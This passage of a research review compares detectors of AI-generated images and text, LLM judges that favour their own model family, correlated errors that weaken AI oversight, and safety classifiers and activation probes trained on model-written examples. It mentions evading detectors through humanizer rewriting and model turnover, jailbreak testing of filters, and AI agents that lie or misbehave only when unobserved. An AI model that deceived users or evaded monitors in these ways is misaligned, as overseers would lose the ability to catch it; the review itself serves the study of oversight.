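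Labelling errors on that scale cannot explain RINE's decline. Suppose that all the labels from early 2023 were right but 9% of the supposed AI images from late 2025 were photographs. If RINE flagged 31% of those photographs and still caught 74.7% of the true AI images, its measured rate would be about 71%. Almost 80% of the supposed AI images would have to be photographs for the rate to fall to 39%.

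Selection is harder to rule out, because the collection contains only images that users thought worth a note, and users' methods of identifying AI images changed over the period. Note writers now often cite answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. If users recognised mainly crude fakes in 2023 and subtler ones in 2025, detection rates would fall even if the mix of AI images on X had stayed the same. Some labels also depend indirectly on the kinds of system the study tested. Gemma, which did best at catching AI images, had also helped to label them.

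### Commercial detectors on text

Published results for text are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5, with the range across the four models.

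| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |

Jabarian and Imas's main results look better still, because they used the test passages themselves to choose the best threshold for each detector and each kind of writing. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of any model's output in any category. Its threshold for novels was 0.0032, a value that a customer would need labelled novels to find. The open detector they included for comparison, trained on GPT-2's output, flagged at least 31% of human passages in every category even with tuned thresholds.

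Epoch AI's test used newer models and each product's default verdict. The three detectors made almost no errors on human text or on AI text from plain prompts, except that Originality.ai raised 19 false alarms, 16 of them on fiction. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of the AI passages that imitated a particular author.

Most of these misses were in scientific writing, where the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some of the misses, the detector judged the authorship "mixed". Counting these as detections would lower the overall miss rate from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero.

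### Why text detectors look so much better

The text and image tests differ in two ways besides the medium. The text detectors are commercial products that their makers keep updating, while most of the image detectors are research models that are not updated after release. The images had also been in circulation, whereas the researchers generated the AI texts for their tests. Two further studies help separate the effects of these differences.

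*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested a commercial image detector, Hive, on images posted on X in the week after OpenAI released its GPT-Image-2 generator. Hive caught 84% of 200 such images and flagged none of 200 photographs. It also identified GPT-Image-2 as the source of most of the images it caught, so Hive's makers had evidently already updated the detector.

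In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They tested four public text detectors, including Binoculars, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Each detector missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

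| Detectors and test material | Synthetic items caught | Real items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten research detectors, circulating images | 16% to 38% | 2% to 26% |
| Hive, circulating images | 84% | 0% |
| Four public detectors, rewritten abstracts | under 33% | 1% |
| Three commercial detectors, plainly prompted text | 99% to 100% | 0% to 4% |

Public detectors did badly on both text and images, and commercial ones did far better. Much of the apparent gap between text and images therefore probably comes from comparing different kinds of detector. But the test materials also differ in difficulty, and Hive's result covers only one generator and photographs from 2014 or earlier.

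**Retraining** is the best-supported explanation. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on the rewritten abstracts. A detector trained on rewrites by the model it was judging typically caught 99.9% of them, again with 1% false positives. One trained only on earlier models from the same company usually still caught over 85%, but the rate fell to 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These were also the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward.

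Text detectors can therefore go out of date as badly as image detectors, but their accuracy falls in jumps rather than steadily. A detector trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8. Age alone doesn't explain the decline, since detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, and one detector in *LLMTrace* did better on newer generators, apparently because its training data contained few old ones.

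Commercial products have the same weakness. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram 3.3.2 missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although it flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. The same version caught every plainly prompted passage in Epoch AI's test. It was already in use in June 2026, before Muse-Glimmer appeared. The task also differed from Epoch AI's, because a rewrite keeps much of the human author's content. Even so, detectors trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught nearly all of them, so the rewrites did contain detectable traces.

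Retraining on output from every model does not fully solve the problem. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, a single detector trained on output from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When they instead ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged any abstract that at least one detector flagged, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of human abstracts.

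Human writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) applied a supervised detector to scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. The detector classified 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of sentences from 2020 as AI-generated. The commercial tests used only human passages from before 2022, so they could not have revealed this problem.

Length affects how well detectors work on text, but it is a poor explanation for why they do worse on images. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. GPTZero missed 13% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's product reviews of that length, compared with 5% of its product reviews of all lengths. Pangram missed only 1.5% of the short ones. An image contains far more data than a 500-word passage, so detectors don't fail on images for lack of material to examine. A small edit is more like a short text, because the generator produced only a little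 of what the detector sees.

**Compression and resizing** probably explain part of the gap. Posting a picture usually changes its pixels, whereas copying text leaves the words intact, and laboratory experiments have shown that such changes to an image can erase a generator's trace. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced RRDataset, a benchmark with images that had been shared several times on social platforms or copied in other ways, such as by screen capture. The ten image detectors that Yu and colleagues tested averaged 71% balanced accuracy on it, compared with 80% across all eight older benchmarks and 58% on WildAIGC-Bench. Processing therefore seems to account for some of the drop in accuracy, although RRDataset also differs in content. The better of the two detectors that Yu and colleagues trained still scored 91% on RRDataset, so processing does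 not explain that detector's poor score on WildAIGC-Bench.

For text, the nearest equivalent to image compression is rewriting. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through the humanizer StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram missed few. Edited text can be as hard for some detectors as processed images, but someone has to decide to edit it, whereas a social network compresses every picture automatically.

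**Test texts that never circulated** may also make text detectors look more accurate than they are, because actual users often combine a model's paragraphs with their own and correct its mistakes. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Doing so would take a collection of circulating texts comparable to WildAIGC-Bench, with reliable evidence of who wrote each text, and none of these studies had such a collection.

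### Learning from newly exposed fakes

If detectors fail because their training examples are out of date, their makers can keep collecting new ones. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for images using fact-checks. The software retrieved 3,841 articles, and a language model kept the 1,539 that discussed AI-generated images and extracted a description of each image. Because an article may also show genuine photographs, a multimodal model then compared the descriptions with the pictures linked to each article. This produced 2,884 images labelled as AI-generated. For the real class, Pantsios and colleagues started with 213,674 recent pictures from news sites and news organisations' social media accounts, and chose those that looked most like the AI images.

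The labels come from fact-checkers' findings rather than from a detector, but the matching can fail. Among 300 images checked by hand, 92% of the labels were right. Some of the mistakes were genuine photographs that people had reused out of context. Including real photographs in the synthetic class is the reverse of contamination, and it could teach a detector to flag dramatic news pictures. Ordinary contamination could also occur in the real class if a news organisation unknowingly published a synthetic image.

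Pantsios and colleagues updated two detectors, RINE and SPAI, with up to 305 images from each of 19 recent generators. They started from versions whose training data already included images found online, and mixed in 5% of the earlier training data so that the detectors would still recognize images from older generators. Average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 72.5% to 80.5% for RINE and from 75.5% to 84.6% for SPAI.

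Most of the gain was on clean images from generators. Accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points for both detectors on the five test sets of such images, but by only 1.4 points for RINE and 4.2 for SPAI on the four sets meant to resemble images found online. For RINE, adding only the generated images lowered average accuracy on those four sets by 1.3 points, while adding only the images from fact-checks raised it by 2.9. A company that updates its detector only with images it makes by prompting each new generator may therefore see excellent test results but little improvement on the images people post.

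Updating RINE without the old examples lowered its accuracy on Chameleon, one of the online test sets, from 79.6% to 66.2%. With them, it fell only to 78.6%.

Pantsios and colleagues also simulated quarterly updates through 2025. Training RINE on data up to March raised its accuracy by 11 points on images from the recent generators, and by 13 points on those from Gemini 3 Pro's image generator, which came out in November. Regular updates can therefore help a detector with some generators that haven't been released yet. The third update slightly lowered the average AUROC, but the fourth raised it to its highest level. Updates always come late, because a fact-checker has to investigate an image before the software can collect it.

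### When nobody can check the answer

A fact-checker can sometimes settle a dispute about a picture by finding the original. Some generators also leave evidence in the picture itself. OpenAI now adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to its images. Ali found it in 36 of 200 GPT-Image-2 images from X and in none of the photographs. All 36 dated from 25 April 2026 or later, and OpenAI had apparently begun adding the watermark shortly before that date. Metadata can also record where a file came from, but X had stripped it from the images.

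In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen every submission to its position paper track. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, it rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Their own test of Pangram suggests that few of these flags were mistakes. The test found a false positive rate of one in 5,000 on abstracts from 2018 or earlier. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one paper on average in a track of about 970 human-written papers, and only about one at the upper end of the margin of error. But this calculation assumes that the rate is the same for papers from 2026.

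The calculation is also little help to an author who disputes a particular flag. Nakajima and Mizuno point out that the burden of contesting a verdict can fall on the author. Drafts and a file's edit history, if they exist, may support the author's account, but they can't rule out that someone typed in a chatbot's text by hand. There is no original to compare the paper with, and usually nobody watched the author write it. The conference has no reliable way to count the papers it rejected by mistake.

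## Experiments on models that judge their own family

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use one when there is no answer key and paying people to read thousands of responses would be too slow or expensive. On the leaderboard AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, a judge compares models' responses to 805 questions, and a model's rank depends on how often it wins. Developers can also train a model by having a judge pick the better of two of its responses, then adjusting the model to write more like that one.

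A judge is often related to the models it compares, because developers tend to use the strongest available model both as the judge and to write training examples for smaller models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0 and two other popular tests. All three also ranked models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from the output of GPT models. If GPT-4 tends to favour its own style, Vicuna may win comparisons because it has picked up that style.

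### Preference leakage

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained three copies of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, each on one generator's responses, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. These copies, called students, started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, because such training may already include other models' output. The three generators then judged every pair of students on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions.

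Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, and let AVG(i, j) be the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score for generators i and j is

½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)].

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% when Gemini was. The first figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so the first figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When two students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3.

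The table shows the scores averaged over the two benchmarks. It includes pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added in a further experiment.

| Generators that also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
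| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score cannot show which of the two judges is biased. It would be about the same whether Gemini favoured its own student by 18 points and GPT-4o was fair, or each favoured its own by nine. All the pairs that include Gemini have high scores, so Gemini may account for much of the effect. A comparison with human annotators' verdicts on responses to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions supports this. Relative to those verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair either, because they would also agree if they both favoured the same student's style.

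The exact size of the score means little because it depends on how the judges' instructions are worded. When Li and colleagues reworded them, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, while the AlpacaEval score fell slightly.

### Closer and more distant relatives

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model, one can have been trained from the other or on its output, or both can belong to the same family. The table shows average scores for Mistral students in experiments based on GPT-4o and Gemini.

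| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had been trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, close version (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second row, a Mistral model learned from the judge's responses and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The judge's bias toward this second-generation student was almost as strong as its bias toward a direct student. The low score in the last row may not be due only to a more distant relationship. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges, and if a judge often guesses, its verdicts will show less bias.

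Training data usually comes from several sources, so Li and colleagues also mixed one generator's responses with human-written text or with other models' responses, keeping the total at 30,000. The score rose as the generator's share increased from 10% to 70%, and there was no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. The training method mattered more. The score was 5.2% when the generator only chose the better of two responses and the student learned from those choices, and −2.7% when the student just saw four of the generator's responses as examples in its prompt. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from students learning to imitate the generator's text.

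To find out what the students had picked up, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses before judging. For GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralising the style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralising the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered the score from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. These results suggest that style and formatting matter more than wording. But any rewriting by a single model makes the responses more alike, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the three effects. The bias was weakest on mathematical questions, which have definite answers, and stronger on writing and programming.

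### Attempts to remove the bias

Li and colleagues tested remedies on pairs of responses that people had already compared, where one response in each pair came from a student of GPT-4. Their measure of bias, which is zero for an unbiased judge, was how often GPT-4 chose its student's response when people preferred the other, minus how often it rejected its student's response when people preferred it.

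| Method | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouring itself | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last method helped much, and it requires a held-out set of similar comparisons for each kind of question. Paraphrasing did not help, which is odd given the results of the rewriting experiment. The two experiments used different judges and measured bias differently, which may explain the conflict.

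There is little evidence on how much preference leakage distorts published rankings. Li and colleagues report that three versions of Vicuna rank an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to rule out other differences between the leaderboards as the cause of the gap.

### Self-preference and the quality of the answers

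An earlier paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), tested whether language models favour their own text when they evaluate news summaries. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If people prefer a model's summaries 80% of the time, the model is not biased for doing the same. Later studies therefore compared a judge's verdicts with an outside standard. Some used mathematics and programming problems, where a response is either right or wrong. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the verdicts of three other language models as the standard. It found that the judge's response style and the data from its later training both affected the remaining bias. But the other models may share the judge's preferences,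 which would make this method underestimate the bias.

Researchers look for bias in cases where a judge votes for its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that the judge may simply be guessing in these cases, because it could not answer the question. As a control, they asked a judge to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and asked again.

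On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being better than the right ones. It gave other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so almost all of its apparent self-preference was confusion about the question. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and other models' about 43%, which leaves 19 points of self-preference, though from only 50 questions. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies and controlled for this confusion in the same way, an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. In the summarisation task of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries.

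The remaining apparent self-preference was mostly in larger models. Their wrong answers may be more convincing than those of other models, which would look like self-preference. However, Roytburg and colleagues got consistent, though less precise, results when they used only substitutes from models of similar accuracy, or only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges from 2025 and 2026. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own responses significantly higher than those of other models, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences between the responses.

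### Preference for the family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that judges favor responses from models in their own family, and that quality does not seem to explain this bias. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Every family judged responses from every pair of families, but no model judged its own responses.

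Their results show that the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, relative to the support other judges gave the same responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi responses 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. The corresponding differences were 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other families can mistake quality for bias. That comparison would suggest a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge (62.0% against 46.0%) and none for the Yi judge (49.7% against 50.1%).

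This comparison controls for a family's general quality. Taking human verdicts into account did not reduce the bias on the smaller set of responses that human annotators had also compared. An average bias of 6.7 points could matter on a leaderboard, since the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was about one point in the version of AlpacaEval 2.0 that Awuni and colleagues examined. A bigger problem with these judges was that swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 55% of cases.

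Other studies found no such bias when judges had a narrower question to answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of how models describe their makers' controversies, found that judge models from seven companies showed no significant partiality toward their own company. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) used GPT-5-mini to rate answers for social bias. Because GPT-5-mini might misjudge answers by its relative GPT-5, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the answers again, and found only small differences that favoured neither side consistently. These results fit Li and colleagues' finding that preference leakage is weakest where the standard is most objective.

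### Errors that the judge shares

A judge with no preference for any style can still overrate a related model. If both have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark the other model's wrong answer as right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

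CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to all the options, instead of only its chosen answers.

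Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models' written answers to exam questions were right, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as right, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

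Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because they were marked correct when they made the same errors as the judge. The judge could not have been favoring anyone's writing, since the responses were only choices among fixed options.

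Similarity between models also matters when one is trained on the other's output. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two models had initially made different errors, because the smaller model's labels can correct only mistakes that the smaller model does not make itself.

### Whether errors are becoming more alike

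Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in answers from over 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points, less than a typical difference in accuracy did.

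Models would agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models may also share errors because the questions they still get wrong are the hardest, or have mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same error. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of numerical estimation questions and found that removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. In that study, too, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

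*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones but shared more of their errors, even after adjustment for item difficulty. Errors were about as strongly correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as between two Gemini judges (0.40). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

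*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of the two best models it tested, from the Claude and Gemini families, while the weaker models' errors correlated at about 0.90. This is the opposite of the trend that Goel and colleagues describe, though it comes from only 62 tasks and one pair of strong models. On multiple-choice tests, two models can also agree on wrong answers without sharing any false belief, because both tend to guess the same letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond overall skill, though it was mostly due to one small model.

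So there is good evidence that models from different companies share many errors, but weaker evidence that the overlap keeps growing as models improve.

### Panels and judges from other families

A common remedy is to use a judge from another family, or a panel of several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. If the average correlation between k judges' errors is φ, the panel is worth about

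k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Even an endless supply of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A panel can still be useful, because finding the best judge takes an answer key.

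Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why changing the family may help so little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that a model and its checker wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, and one checks the other. Both would accept 4% of false claims if their errors were independent, but 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. A checker from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the share both accept to 8.2%. A checker from the same family that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce that share to 6.3%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. In this example, the checker's accuracy matters more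 than its family.

The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured them in pairs of open models, within and across families, by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in pairs from the same family and 8.9% in pairs from different families. With another method of reading the verdicts, the shares were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

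They also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also accept that it is greater, they must share an error. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest choosing models by how they write. They measured how well two models' responses to the same prompts compress together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority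 vote than other groups of similar accuracy.

### Judging compared with detecting

A model can easily predict text from its own family, which can help a likelihood-based detector such as Binoculars if its scoring model is related to the generator. The same familiarity may bias judges toward their own family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token a typical probability of about 50% in responses from their own family, compared with 25% in responses from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured family bias by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the bias, since predictable text may have other qualities that judges rate highly.

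A judge can be biased by a fingerprint it can't identify. When Li and colleagues asked judges whether a response came from their own student, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained on the students' responses correctly identified which of the three students wrote a text 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A developer who suspects preference leakage would therefore learn more from a trained detector than from asking the judge.

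Preference leakage, where a student scores well when the same model taught and judged it, closely resembles evaluation leakage in detectors, where a detector scores well when the same generator wrote its training and test essays. The score doesn't reveal the problem in either case. Using a judge to filter out bad training examples can also leave in the errors that the judge shares, just as cleaning an archive with an old detector leaves in the essays that the detector missed.

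The analogy between detectors and judges breaks down because the fingerprint is evidence of who wrote a text, not of whether an answer is good. It helps a detector, but a judge uses it as a shortcut, so its verdicts become less reliable the more closely it is related to the model it judges. Traits common to all models help a detector catch generators it has never seen, but they leave a panel of judges with the same blind spots. Park and Owens' image detector benefited from hundreds of additional generators, whereas Kohli's panel gained almost nothing from adding judges after the fifth.

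Labels are also much harder to get for judging than for detection. A detector's builder can generate labelled synthetic text, but for open-ended questions people have to decide which response is better, and they often disagree. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

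## Safety classifiers trained on model-written examples

A safety classifier labels text by what it does. A company might use one to block chatbot answers about making chemical weapons, or to raise an alarm when an AI agent lies to its user. A model can write both the harmful and the harmless training examples, so developers can't label an example by who wrote it, as they can when training a detector of AI-generated text.

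Developers still have models write many of the examples, because real ones are hard to get. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary traffic, and users' conversations are private. Serious deception by AI agents may be even rarer. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) note that it could be rare because training has made models behave well, or because a model misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught. Developers also don't want to let an agent damage a real system to collect an example of sabotage.

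### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built a filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it restricts content such as how to acquire controlled chemicals and permits content such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

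A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote requests of every kind on the list, and both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removed any refusals. Because one model wrote both classes, the classifier could not easily use writing style to tell them apart. The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one, since a classifier that never saw harmless chemistry questions might learn to block all questions about chemistry.

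Models then augmented the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by writing disguised versions of the harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless material, which they collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

They then fine-tuned two language models on this data. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

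In automated tests, the protected chatbot refused over 95% of disguised harmful requests held out from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. People had tested an earlier version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But that version refused far more requests than the later one.

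### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the synthetic training data but judged each answer together with its request. To save money, they screened all traffic with a cheap first stage and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

The first stage of the final system is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model uses to represent each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Since the chatbot computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation.

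The table compares four systems from the paper. The cost column sets the extra computing that the previous generation needs at 100.

| System | Cost | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
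| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The table suggests that little of this drop comes from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation already refused only 0.073%. The saving in compute is much clearer. The weakness rates in the last three rows are based on two, five and one discoveries, so the differences between them mean little.

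The 0.05% figure is also an upper bound on wrongful refusals, since some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. It does not measure how many dangerous requests in real traffic the system missed.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well a probe trained on invented conversations works on other material. The probe is meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm. A request for medical advice is one example.

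The researchers had GPT-4o write the training examples. When they asked only for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on telltale words. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

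McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The average AUROC was above 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. They therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and checking what the probes flag with a model that requires more compute.

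The probe still relied on some shortcuts after the cleaning. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes shifted its classification towards low-stakes.

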